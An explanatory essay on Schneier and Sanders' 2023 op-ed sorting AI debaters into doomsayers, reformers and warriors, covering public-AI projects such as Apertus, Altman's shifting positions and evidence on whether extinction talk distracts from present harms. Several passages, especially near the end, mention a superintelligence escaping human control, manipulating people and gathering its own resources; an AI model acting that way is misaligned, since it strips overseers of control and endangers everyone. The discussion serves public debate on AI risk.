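# Schneier and Sanders' "The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions": doomsayers, reformers and warriors

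## What did the essay argue, and what prompted it?

*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* is an opinion essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders about the politics of artificial intelligence, which The New York Times published on 28 September 2023. Schneier is a security technologist known for his books on cryptography and computer security. He was a fellow and lecturer at the Harvard Kennedy School, according to the October 2023 issue of his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. Sanders is a data scientist who was a fellow at the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre, in 2020–21. According to the center, he builds open technology that helps people take part in making public policy.

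Schneier and Sanders sort the people who argue about AI in public into three factions. Doomsayers fear that AI could wipe out or enslave humanity, reformers fight harms that AI already causes, and warriors talk about national security and competition. The essay asks readers to look for the interests behind what each group says. Schneier reposted it on his blog on 9 October under the title *AI Risks*.

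### The setting in 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and within a few months AI was front-page news and a topic in legislatures. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit working on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The request was narrower than much of the coverage implied. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to ban AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market.

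More than 30,000 people signed the letter, and many specialists in AI policy attacked it. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) treats that dispute as a sign of a new conflict, partly about identity, between people who worry most about AI's existing social effects and people who worry most about the future risks of powerful systems. The two research communities are usually called AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics studies and tries to correct the harm that AI systems do to people now, for instance through bias, surveillance or exploited labour. AI safety tries to keep AI systems, especially very capable future ones, from causing catastrophe or escaping human control.

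A second public statement followed on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a single sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 names. The statement brought front-page coverage to existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

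Schneier was one of the signatories. On 1 June, surprised by the headlines, he wrote in a blog post, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He considered it a serious danger on a level with nuclear war and pandemics, but "not something to panic over", and he had taken the statement to mean the same. He thought that matching the effort governments spend on future pandemics was a very low bar. He conceded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction", and added that he ought to learn not to sign group statements.

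In the post, Schneier also explained his doubts. He agreed with Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan that a runaway AI would need a scientific advance nobody could yet anticipate, and that harms from existing systems therefore deserved more weight. He quoted his 2018 book, in which he called the fear of AI a mirror of our own society. He also borrowed the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that people will have plenty of warning, because they will have to deal with a series of annoying and belligerent machines before anyone builds a truly dangerous one. But Schneier thought catastrophe was possible in another way, because AI and robots act directly on the physical world and are vulnerable to what security engineers call class breaks, where one flaw lets an attacker defeat every system of the same kind.

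The September essay repeats much of this earlier material, including Brooks's argument and the idea that fear of AI is really about society. The essay names Hinton and Bengio as leading doomsayers, but Schneier and Sanders never mention that one of them had signed the same statement as Hinton and Bengio four months earlier.

Schneier's later record is hard to place on either side. In June 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, included him in *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). His blurb recommended the institute's book to both sceptics and believers as a sober account of "the very real risks of AI", but did not endorse the claim in its title. A year later, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) called the goal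 of replacing humans with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) "fanciful and anti-social".

### From vocabulary to motive

Schneier and Sanders open the essay by complaining that researchers and executives constantly warn about AI but shout at each other instead of agreeing on what to do. They argue that this is because the dispute is only partly about AI. It is also a fight over power, including who gets resources and who has to answer for harm.

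The camps describe the problem in different terms: safety, ethics or integrity, security, and economics. The essay groups the last two under one faction, the warriors. A reader can use these terms to guess which camp a speaker belongs to, and from that what the speaker wants. Lawmakers who don't do this will take proposals at face value and, Schneier and Sanders warn, may miss what those proposals would do.

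Schneier and Sanders' most concrete case is regulation. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were asking for AI rules that, they said, would protect the public from criminals and terrorists. Schneier and Sanders argue that a dominant company can afford to comply more easily than a start-up can, so the rules would probably protect the market position of the companies that asked for them. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes rules to serve the firms those rules ought to restrain. The point is strong, though a legislator could work out the cost of compliance without guessing at Altman's or Zuckerberg's private motives.

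Schneier and Sanders look for the doomsayers' motives in philosophy as well as money. They connect part of the safety camp to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time, and to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority of our time. They allow that both sound reasonable, but think a dogmatic longtermist would willingly make people today worse off to prevent a prophesied extinction. Within an hour and a half of the essay being reposted, a reader disputed the link to longtermism. The reader wrote that many people now expected human-level AI within ten years, so one could worry about it without caring much about the far future.

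Schneier and Sanders present their method as only "one way to decode" the debate, and they don't apply it evenly. They side openly with the reformers, whose concerns they call well documented and urgent. They say that some people who use the language of security have genuine concerns about national security and others simply want money. So even by their account, the same words can come from different motives, and a listener would need to know more about the speaker, such as who pays them.

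### Fear of AI as fear of corporations

After describing the three factions, Schneier and Sanders discuss what they think everyone is really afraid of. They draw on the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who sees fears of existential risk from AI as fundamentally fears of uncontrolled capitalism. His example is the paper clip maximizer, an imaginary machine that is told to make paper clips and uses up all of Earth's resources doing so. Chiang sees it as a caricature of a start-up's business plan, which is to pursue one number and let other people bear the damage.

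The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi make a related argument about another monster, the shoggoth. AI researchers had been comparing language models to shoggoths, the artificial servants that rebel against their makers in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. Farrell and Shalizi reply that "we've lived among shoggoths for centuries". Schneier and Sanders apply the line to monopolistic platforms that feed on other people's work and ingenuity.

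This diagnosis determines the essay's remedies. If the danger is a powerful organisation pursuing profit without restraint, then societies have long experience with it and already have some of the tools to deal with it. That experience would be less reassuring if a machine could escape its owner's control, since rules that bind the owner would then address only part of the problem. Schneier and Sanders don't discuss that possibility at any length. They rely on Brooks's assurance that there will be time to change course.

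Schneier and Sanders first propose strengthening the rules already known to limit corporate power. They also want governments to require more transparency from companies while AI is still in development, and to apply legal standards to what people and companies do with it, so that founders and corporations can be held to account. They believe that left and right could agree on this. Their most distinctive remedy is an AI public option. The term comes from the American health care debate, where it means a government insurance plan that competes with private ones. In AI, it would be a publicly directed development project that acts as a counterweight to the companies and a platform for ethical work. The essay describes the idea in two sentences and doesn't propose a budget or an institution to run it.

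### The public option since 2023

Schneier and Sanders argued for public AI before they wrote the essay, and they have kept developing the idea since. In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) recall that they and Farrell were arguing for it within weeks of ChatGPT's release. A later essay, *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, compares it to public roads and the postal service, which guarantee access and set a standard for private firms. Their book *Rewiring Democracy* (2025) argues that a public alternative is essential to steering AI in democracy's favour.

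Governments had begun to build such models. Singapore has developed a family called SEA-LION since 2023, though recent versions mostly adapt models from Google and Alibaba. Spain released ALIA in January 2025, to a rocky reception. Sanders and Schneier most often cite Apertus, a large language model released on 2 September 2025 by two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre.

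Apertus is more open than most models described as open. Anyone can download its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and inspect its training code and data. The team removed more than 2.5 million documents from its sources because their owners had opted out of AI training. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, about the size of leading models from 2023. The computing ran on Swiss hydropower, and Sanders and Schneier estimate that it would have cost between $36 million and $100 million at commercial prices.

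Apertus is also much weaker than its commercial competitors. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the Apertus team reported 69.6%, while GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when Apertus launched, scored above 92%. The authors compare Apertus's results to those of the model behind the original ChatGPT.

A year later, the record was mixed. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reported four million downloads, at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derivative models, including a version of SEA-LION. The canton of Ticino has chosen Apertus to translate administrative documents, including sensitive papers from its migration office. But Liip, a Zurich agency that tested the model for answering citizens' questions, had not yet used it for a client. A Ticino firm that uses and likes Apertus judged that the first version was about two years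 behind the best American models at launch. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, added image and audio understanding and improved reasoning. The team plans to release version 2.0 in 2027.

In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) describe the public option proposed in 2023 as a baseline that private companies must meet or exceed to win business. Apertus can't set that baseline for raw ability, and its makers aren't trying to make it do so. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in the CSCS (2026) announcement of version 1.5 that the project aims to build trustworthy, transparent AI rather than compete with the companies' frontier models. Sanders and Schneier base their case on transparency, sustainability and respect for copyright, where they think Apertus is far ahead. They call it "suggestive" of how public institutions could put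 pressure on companies, but they name no company that has changed its behaviour as a result.

The other half of the essay's proposal is public control, which Switzerland's publicly funded model, Apertus, hardly has yet. The Apertus team wrote a charter of Swiss civic principles to guide the model's behaviour and tested it in a survey of about 140 residents, who overwhelmingly agreed with it. But Sanders and Schneier found that political institutions have little say, which is how the scientists want it. As a result, there is less public oversight than citizens would expect of an electricity or water utility.

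Others have adopted the phrase "public option." Current AI, an international partnership launched at the 2025 Paris AI summit, says it is building a public option for AI and is raising $2.5 billion over five years. According to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*, the partnership's first prototype runs on Apertus, the Swiss model.

In North America the public option is still mostly a proposal. In *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026), Schneier and Sanders urged Ottawa to spend its $2 billion computing programme on a Canadian public model instead of on attracting private capital. In June 2026 they responded to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the United States to take half the stock of the leading AI companies. They shared his goals and did not oppose the plan outright, but they thought energy taxes and a public option would serve those goals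 better. They argued that a government that owns shares will want them to rise, and cited Norway, whose oil holdings they believe have held back its climate policy. They wrote at the time that the public option was not meant to seize corporate AI as a public asset.

Two months later, Schneier and Sanders went further, arguing that if OpenAI and Anthropic fail in the financial markets, the United States should nationalize both, run their research as national laboratories and their data centres like public utilities, and pay the staff on civil-service scales. The 2023 essay had called for a public competitor alongside the companies. Under the new plan, two of the companies would become the public option.

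## Who are the doomsayers, reformers and warriors, and whose interests does each serve?

Schneier and Sanders want more public control over AI, partly because they distrust many of the people who dominate the debate about it. They divide those people into doomsayers, reformers and warriors, and criticize the doomsayers and warriors much more than the reformers.

### The doomsayers

Schneier and Sanders consider the doomsayers the loudest group. Doomsayers fear that a superintelligent AI that nobody can govern will kill everyone or enslave humanity. They talk about safety and compare AI to nuclear weapons, shoggoths or the paper clip maximizer. Schneier and Sanders think this sounds like science fiction, but add that "these people are serious".

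The essay names Hinton and Bengio as the doomsayers' leading scientists and suggests a motive for them. For years they argued with critics who doubted that a computer could imitate the human mind. Having won that argument, they now "appear deeply invested" in the idea that their creations have no limits. This accuses them of pride more than greed, and Schneier and Sanders give no evidence for the accusation beyond the two men's careers. It also fits poorly with Hinton and Bengio's 2023 warnings about the field they had helped to create.

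The other prominent doomsayers in the essay are rich, but the interest Schneier and Sanders see them serving is mainly ideological. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, co-founded leading centres for the study of AI safety. Schneier and Sanders write that people widely believe he has made dismissive remarks about climate change because he thinks it trivial next to AI. Elon Musk, they report, wants people of great culture and intelligence to have more children, and wants to give only parents the vote and to populate Mars. They tie this wealth to effective altruism and longtermism, which they say were both popular with cryptocurrency investors such as the disgraced billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried.

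None of this bears on whether AI could kill everyone. The reader of Schneier on Security who disputed the link to longtermism also asked what Musk's views on other subjects had to do with AI risk, and thought the passage read like an attempt to discredit the concern by association. The list of people who signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives this objection some support. It includes the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock, who surely don't consider climate change trivial. It also includes Marian Croak, who was in charge of responsible AI at Google, and the essay associates the phrase "responsible AI" with reformers.

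Schneier and Sanders also cite the technology historian David C. Brock, who calls fears like the doomsayers' "wishful worries", meaning problems that it would be nice to have. Someone who worries about an all-powerful AI assumes that the technology will work extremely well, while other people are suffering from technology that works badly.

The other argument is Rodney Brooks's view that the dangers will not be sudden. In an essay on seven mistakes people make when predicting the future of AI, Brooks (2017) describes the Hollywood scenario, in which a film adds one new thing to the present world. In *Bicentennial Man*, a humanoid robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper. In *Blade Runner*, the detective uses a pay phone to call a robot that is almost indistinguishable from a human. Brooks thinks pessimists about AI make the same mistake when they imagine a superintelligence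 arriving in today's world, because by then people would have changed both the machines and their surroundings.

Schneier and Sanders make Brooks's claim more reassuring than it was. Brooks allowed that there might be challenges, and said only that they "will not be as suddenly unexpected as many people think". They turn this into a promise that people will see existential risks coming and have time to change course. But people can see a danger coming for years and still fail to agree on what to do about it.

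Schneier and Sanders also point out that many researchers among the doomsayers are developing AI as fast as they can, and conclude that a pause is unrealistic. It might instead show that no laboratory will stop unless its rivals have to stop too, which would be a reason for a binding rule. Schneier and Sanders think nobody should dismiss the nightmare scenarios out of hand, but that people should weigh them against AI's benefits and not let them distract from more immediate concerns.

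### The reformers

Reformers fear a society in which machines encode and enforce humanity's worst instincts. Most of Schneier and Sanders' examples were already happening in 2023. Police and courts disproportionately arrest and punish people of colour, and hiring systems rate résumés lower if they seem to come from women. Powerful countries are automating their military interventions. Doomsayers imagine AI enslavement as something like *The Matrix*, while reformers point to contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work for OpenAI at low pay.

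The essay names four reformers who talk about ethics: the data journalist Meredith Broussard, the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, and Safiya Umoja Noble, who studies racism in search engines. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, and the sociologist Ruha Benjamin named her laboratory after Ida B. Wells, the journalist who documented lynching in the United States. Schneier and Sanders chose these two organisations because their names explicitly present the problem as a social one.

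Other reformers talk about integrity and want technology companies to take an oath to consider the public's benefit alongside their own, or even above it. They cite social media companies' failure to control hate speech. They also call for civic education to help people understand AI, and for humans to stay at the centre of AI systems. Schneier and Sanders think the companies have made these demands more urgent by removing safeguards. Their main example is Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team. By their account, Google dismissed her for pointing out the risks of ever-larger language models.

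Schneier and Sanders observe that many leading reformers are women, people of colour or LGBTQ, though they concede that nobody has counted. They think these reformers are often motivated by their own experience of being harmed by algorithms and by ties to the communities most exposed to misuse. They point out that the group's concerns are far older than modern AI, and add that even people who fear extinction should demand that AI not exploit anyone today.

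### The warriors

Warriors talk about national security and competitiveness, and Schneier and Sanders find two stories among them. In one, which recalls the years after 11 September 2001, terrorists, criminals and psychopaths get hold of technologies of mass destruction. In the other, which recalls the Cold War, the United States loses an arms race to China. These stories can lead to opposite policies, because a government that fears terrorists will want to restrict who can use powerful AI, while one that fears China will want American companies to build it faster. The terrorism story is also close to what many doomsayers worry about, since terrorists with a weapon of mass destruction could cause a global catastrophe.

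Schneier and Sanders also explain how people can profit from making the warriors' argument. Technologies critical to defence usually face less oversight and fewer limits on profit. If the armed forces appear to be falling behind, legislators raise military budgets, and much of the money goes to contractors. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned American policymakers about China while investing in national security himself.

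Altman and Zuckerberg asked for rules that Schneier and Sanders expected to protect large incumbents. But in Europe, where legislators were writing a broad AI law, big American companies pleaded to keep their general-purpose AI out of its strictest rules. Large companies may accept rules that burden their rivals more and resist rules that burden themselves more, which would explain both kinds of lobbying. So a legislator can learn very little from a company's request for regulation until the company says which rules it wants.

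Schneier and Sanders conclude that the warriors misunderstand how science works now. AI research is international, so no country will win a monopoly on it. They agree that national security matters, but want readers to keep in mind who stands to profit.

### The three groups side by side

| | Doomsayers | Reformers | Warriors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feared outcome** | AI kills or enslaves humanity | Machines entrench prejudice, surveillance and exploitation | Terrorists gain weapons of mass destruction, or China wins an arms race |
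| **Vocabulary** | Safety | Ethics, integrity | Security, economics |
| **People named** | Hinton, Bengio, Tallinn, Musk, Bankman-Fried | Broussard, Noble, Chowdhury, O'Neil, Buolamwini, Benjamin, Gebru | Altman, Zuckerberg, Schmidt, Hoffman |
| **Interest ascribed** | Belief in their own creations; the ideology of a wealthy elite | None that is self-serving; experience of harm and ties to those harmed | Money for technology companies, agencies and contractors; for some, real concern about security |
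| **Verdict** | Worth some attention, but overhyped and a possible distraction | Right, and urgent | Partly legitimate, but mistaken about science and often self-interested |

### Do all three crave power?

According to the headline, all three factions crave power, but Schneier and Sanders never accuse the reformers of it. They may not have chosen the wording, because newspaper editors usually write the headlines, and Schneier reposted the piece under a milder title. Reformers do want laws and the attention of regulators, which are both forms of power. But everyone with a political aim wants those things, so if that is what the headline means, readers learn nothing about AI from it.

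The omission matters because the essay offers its method as a way to read anyone in the debate, and the reformers have some interests too. O'Neil, for example, founded a company that audits algorithms, and such companies get more work when governments require audits. This doesn't make her insincere or her criticism of biased algorithms wrong. A doomsayer who raises money for safety research deserves the same allowance, but Schneier and Sanders are less ready to make it.

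The essay also describes four vocabularies under only three headings, because Schneier and Sanders put both security and economics under the warriors. That heading therefore covers people who disagree about the main question in AI policy: officials worried about an attack, executives who ask for regulation, and investors who oppose it. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the start-up Inflection AI, wanted "not to slow down technology but to accelerate it", a view that other writers treat as a separate camp.

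Altman and Hoffman had little in common in 2023 except a financial interest in AI. If that is enough to make someone a warrior, then Schneier and Sanders have switched from sorting people by vocabulary to sorting them by financial interest. Even a single company can be hard to place in one faction. Hoffman co-founded Inflection, but its chief executive at the time, Mustafa Suleyman, signed the extinction statement.

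### Where does Sam Altman belong?

Altman also signed the statement, which should make him a doomsayer. By the same test, Schneier would be one too, since WRAL TechWire listed his name beside those of Altman and Hinton. The test would also separate Altman from Zuckerberg, though the essay classes both as warriors. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed the statement, "but notably not Meta", according to *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong.

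Altman's vocabulary doesn't show which faction he belongs to. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, used nearly all the language that the essay assigns to doomsayers, reformers and warriors. He described OpenAI's safety testing at length, discussed privacy, disinformation and the effect of AI on jobs, and promised to help the United States keep its lead in AI.

Altman also called regulation "essential" and suggested that the government require a licence or registration for models above a certain level of capability. In a joint post that The Decoder covered, he and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued against applying similar standards to technology far below the level that worried them. Most start-ups would therefore have escaped the strictest rules. Those trying to catch up with OpenAI would not have, so Schneier and Sanders' complaint about start-ups still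 applies to the competitors OpenAI had most reason to fear.

Two years later Altman returned to the Senate for a hearing that Fortune (2025) described as focused on winning the AI race against China. This time, Tech Policy Press reported, he said it would be "disastrous" to make developers vet their systems before release, and he asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". He had moved much closer to Hoffman's position, but the essay's scheme would not show this change because both positions belong to warriors.

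Altman's position shifted again in 2026. In August he said he worried that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI (SiliconANGLE, 2026), which is close to Schneier and Sanders' fear. In September he called the US government's review of an unreleased OpenAI model a "productive process" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026), though the review was voluntary.

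On 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that they look at AI through "three overlapping lenses: commercial, national, and human". They also said it was imperative to keep building smarter AI. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, compared the news to a headline from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, because Altman runs one of the world's biggest AI laboratories.

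"The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions" sorts people as if their fears, words, financial interests and policies go together. Of these, only Altman's financial interest has stayed roughly the same. It could explain why he wanted licences in 2023, which would have burdened rivals, and why he opposed mandatory vetting in 2025, which would have burdened OpenAI. It could also explain the proposal of November 2026, since shared limits would bind OpenAI's competitors. But because his financial interest could explain all of these positions, it would not have helped anyone predict which one he would take next. He may also have been sincere each time.

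A legislator can learn more from the proposals themselves. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman had not said where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Those gaps would be just as serious if Bengio or Gebru had written the proposal.

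## What did critics object to, and do the objections hold?

Several readers thought Schneier and Sanders should have spent less time on who the doomsayers are and more on whether they are right. Few people seem to have answered the essay in print, and most of the direct response that is easy to find comes from these readers, in the 46 comments under the repost on Schneier on Security. Many of those comments are about other things, such as cryptocurrency, deforestation and how the police question witnesses. NLW, the host of the podcast The AI Breakdown, also devoted an episode to the essay, reading excerpts and discussing what Schneier and Sanders might have missed.

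One commenter, Daniel Speyer, begged Schneier to "engage with the arguments" instead of the demographics. Another, Tariq, objected from the reformers' side that the essay mentions Gebru only because Google dismissed her and never discusses the "stochastic parrots" paper she wrote with Emily Bender. Tariq reads that paper as suggesting that AI may be far less useful than either its promoters or the doomsayers believe. Both complaints are fair, because the essay also says a good deal about the reformers' backgrounds and little about the research behind their claims.

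Academics have answered similar claims at greater length, but those claims were made by other writers. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs arguments that critics such as Gebru and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made in interviews and opinion pieces. The replies in both papers apply to Schneier and Sanders only where their essay makes the same argument.

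### Does it matter who is speaking?

One reader called the passage on Musk discredit by association, and as far as the risk itself goes, that reader was right. Whether a machine could escape human control depends on how the machine works, not on anyone's wealth. An anonymous commenter similarly noted that any popular idea has some strange or bad followers, whether or not it is true. The passage makes more sense as an argument about power. If Musk wants to give only parents the vote, that is a reason to keep him from writing the rules for AI, but not a reason to think AI is safe.

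People on the other side also speculate about motives. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a mathematician who sympathizes mostly with AI safety, suggests two reasons why some AI ethicists dismiss existential risk. They may have mocked science fiction so often that they came to believe their own jokes, or they may see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalized groups and so struggle with a danger that would kill everyone equally. He calls this the most speculative part of his essay, and it follows a long defence of the claim that the risk is real, whereas Schneier and Sanders discuss motives with much less argument about the risk itself.

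Eric Schmidt is a harder case because his financial interest bears directly on his testimony. He invests in national security, so he would gain from his warnings about China whether or not they were true. A lawmaker should therefore get a second opinion, but it has to address China rather than Schmidt's investments.

So far, Schneier and Sanders have been right that no country will win a monopoly on AI, as Singapore's use of Alibaba's models and Switzerland's Apertus suggest. But Schmidt's warning doesn't depend on a monopoly, because a country can lose an arms race to a rival with a fairly short lead at the wrong time. China's strong industry is evidence against an American monopoly, but it is also a reason to take Schmidt seriously.

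Schmidt has changed his mind about extinction, too. Swoboda and colleagues recall that in 2016 he suggested people would notice a murderous AI and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning that AI posed an existential risk, mainly because of what malicious people might do with it. A lawmaker can't work out which of these opinions to believe from what Schmidt owns.

The best reply for Schneier and Sanders is that lawmakers often have to rely on testimony. Schneier and Sanders never quite say this, though they do warn lawmakers against missing the "subtext" of what they hear. A senator can't rerun an AI company's safety tests, and even specialists see only part of the evidence. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and their risks, reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence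 METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to take some of METR's conclusions on trust.

METR also showed a better way to deal with possible conflicts of interest than guessing at motives. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In another METR publication, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review and had redacted nothing. Readers can use this information to judge what might be missing, whereas the suggestion that Hinton and Bengio are too invested in their own creations is much harder to use.

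### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Schneier and Sanders don't want fears of extinction to "strategically distract" people from more immediate concerns. Yet they also write that society can deal with several problems at once. If so, the distraction claim needs evidence that fears of extinction draw attention away from those concerns.

Häggström explains why attention to extinction could either reduce or increase attention to bias. If society has a fixed amount of attention for the dangers of AI, more for extinction means less for bias. But concern about extinction might get people interested in AI's dangers generally, including bias. The effect may also differ for public concern, money and lawmakers' time.

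The best evidence is on public concern. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five news items on one topic, either existential risk, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. They then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, or how much those outcomes would matter.

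After reading the items about existential risk, people thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The items did not consistently make people worry less about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people thought AI somewhat more capable of causing those harms too, by 0.18 points. One result from the second experiment favoured the distraction claim, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (adjusted p = 0.051). People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

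*Existential risk narratives* therefore gives good evidence against a strong distraction effect on individuals. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is more than the mixed results can support. The participants read a few items once, and years of news coverage might affect people differently. They could also rate one danger highly without having to rate another lower.

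Häggström reviews an earlier, much smaller experiment by Friedrich (2023), with 82 people. Those who worried more about AI safety also tended to worry more about biased AI (a correlation of 0.28). Thinking about safety first didn't lower concern about bias on any measure, and it raised support for policies against bias. With so few people and several measures, the one positive effect could easily be due to chance.

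Extinction may not even compete very strongly for the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about existential risk have failed to mobilize people for long. They cite their test of messages on 1,063 people as evidence that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health.

Most of the evidence on funding comes from Erich Grunewald's 2023 study, which Häggström also reviews. Grunewald looked at what happened to AI ethics after extinction became front-page news that spring. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. Ford's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount roughly quadrupled. In November ten foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. But foundations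 can take many months to decide on grants, and nobody knows what they would have given if extinction had stayed out of the news.

Grunewald also estimated how Google searches for existential risk affected searches for other topics. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, interest in copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. For most topics he found no clear effect. His model controlled for general interest in AI, but any other event that affected both kinds of search would distort the results. Häggström thinks AI ethics clearly gained attention and resources during 2023, but that too much else was happening to say why.

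The effect on lawmakers is the hardest to judge. Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. But three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 covered subjects related to existential risk. International summits tend to choose global problems, so this may be weak evidence about national laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research arguing that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible, but it treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question, even after Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

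The word "strategically" also implies that some people distract the public on purpose. Swoboda and colleagues find this an odd plan for a company, since frightening lawmakers invites regulation, and the tobacco and energy industries usually played down their dangers. But the plan is somewhat less odd because a company might welcome regulation that hurts its rivals more, as Schneier and Sanders suspected of Altman and Zuckerberg.

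The interests of people who reject the distraction claim are worth checking, as Schneier and Sanders recommend. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the letter calling for a pause. Häggström openly favours AI safety. A bigger problem is that Swoboda et al. and Häggström rely heavily on Grunewald, so they add little independent evidence. Emma Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced her results, so she seems unlikely to be biased towards the doomsayers.

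The critics have the stronger argument about public opinion. Schneier and Sanders could still be right about money and lawmakers' time, but they offered no evidence.

### Is the danger far off?

Schneier and Sanders describe extinction as a "far-future" risk, but Medo, the commenter who disputed the link to longtermism, had pointed to the ten-year forecasts. Another commenter, Ivo, wrote that doomsayers worry about what happens shortly after someone builds a superintelligence, which many of them expected this century if not this decade. Matt was unimpressed, writing that researchers had been predicting strong AI within ten years since the 1960s and that his own professor was joking about it in 1998.

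The forecasts really had changed. According to Häggström, the most respected forecast of 2020 put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away, while by 2024 many estimates were under ten years. People closer to San Francisco also gave shorter estimates, which might make an outsider suspicious. Häggström wants to stop calling these risks "long-term". He has also become less keen on making longtermist arguments in public, because it is simpler to tell people that AI might kill them and their families within years.

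Matt's history is a good reason to doubt the forecasts. But Schneier and Sanders were describing what doomsayers care about, and by 2023 many doomsayers no longer thought the danger was distant. The label has become less accurate since then. Häggström singled out the ability to do AI research, because AI that improves AI could make progress much faster. By late 2026 METR was assessing how far that was already happening at Anthropic.

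Medo also objected to the warning that a dogmatic longtermist would sacrifice people's well-being today. Medo wrote that societies already accept some sacrifices to limit climate change, so the question is how much to give up for how much safety. This reply is awkward for Schneier and Sanders because they criticize Tallinn for reportedly dismissing climate change.

### Would people see it coming?

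Even if the danger is near, Schneier and Sanders think that rules already known to limit corporate power would help a great deal. Swoboda and colleagues examine a similar argument, that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as greed and carelessness, so dealing with those failings is enough. They reply that some disasters might have no obvious culprit. Several researchers could each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when others combined their results. If that counts as a human failing, so does every technological disaster, and the advice to deal with human failings becomes too broad to be useful. Somebody would still have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most.

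Schneier and Sanders also rely on Brooks's view that the dangers won't be sudden. This resembles what Swoboda and colleagues call the checkpoints argument, that humanity would pass several points at which it could still intervene. People could use such a checkpoint only if they knew they had reached it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that intervention would work after someone had built a superintelligence, since it could manipulate people and find its own resources. They are more hopeful about intervening before then, and they treat the 2023 letter calling for a pause as an attempt to do so.

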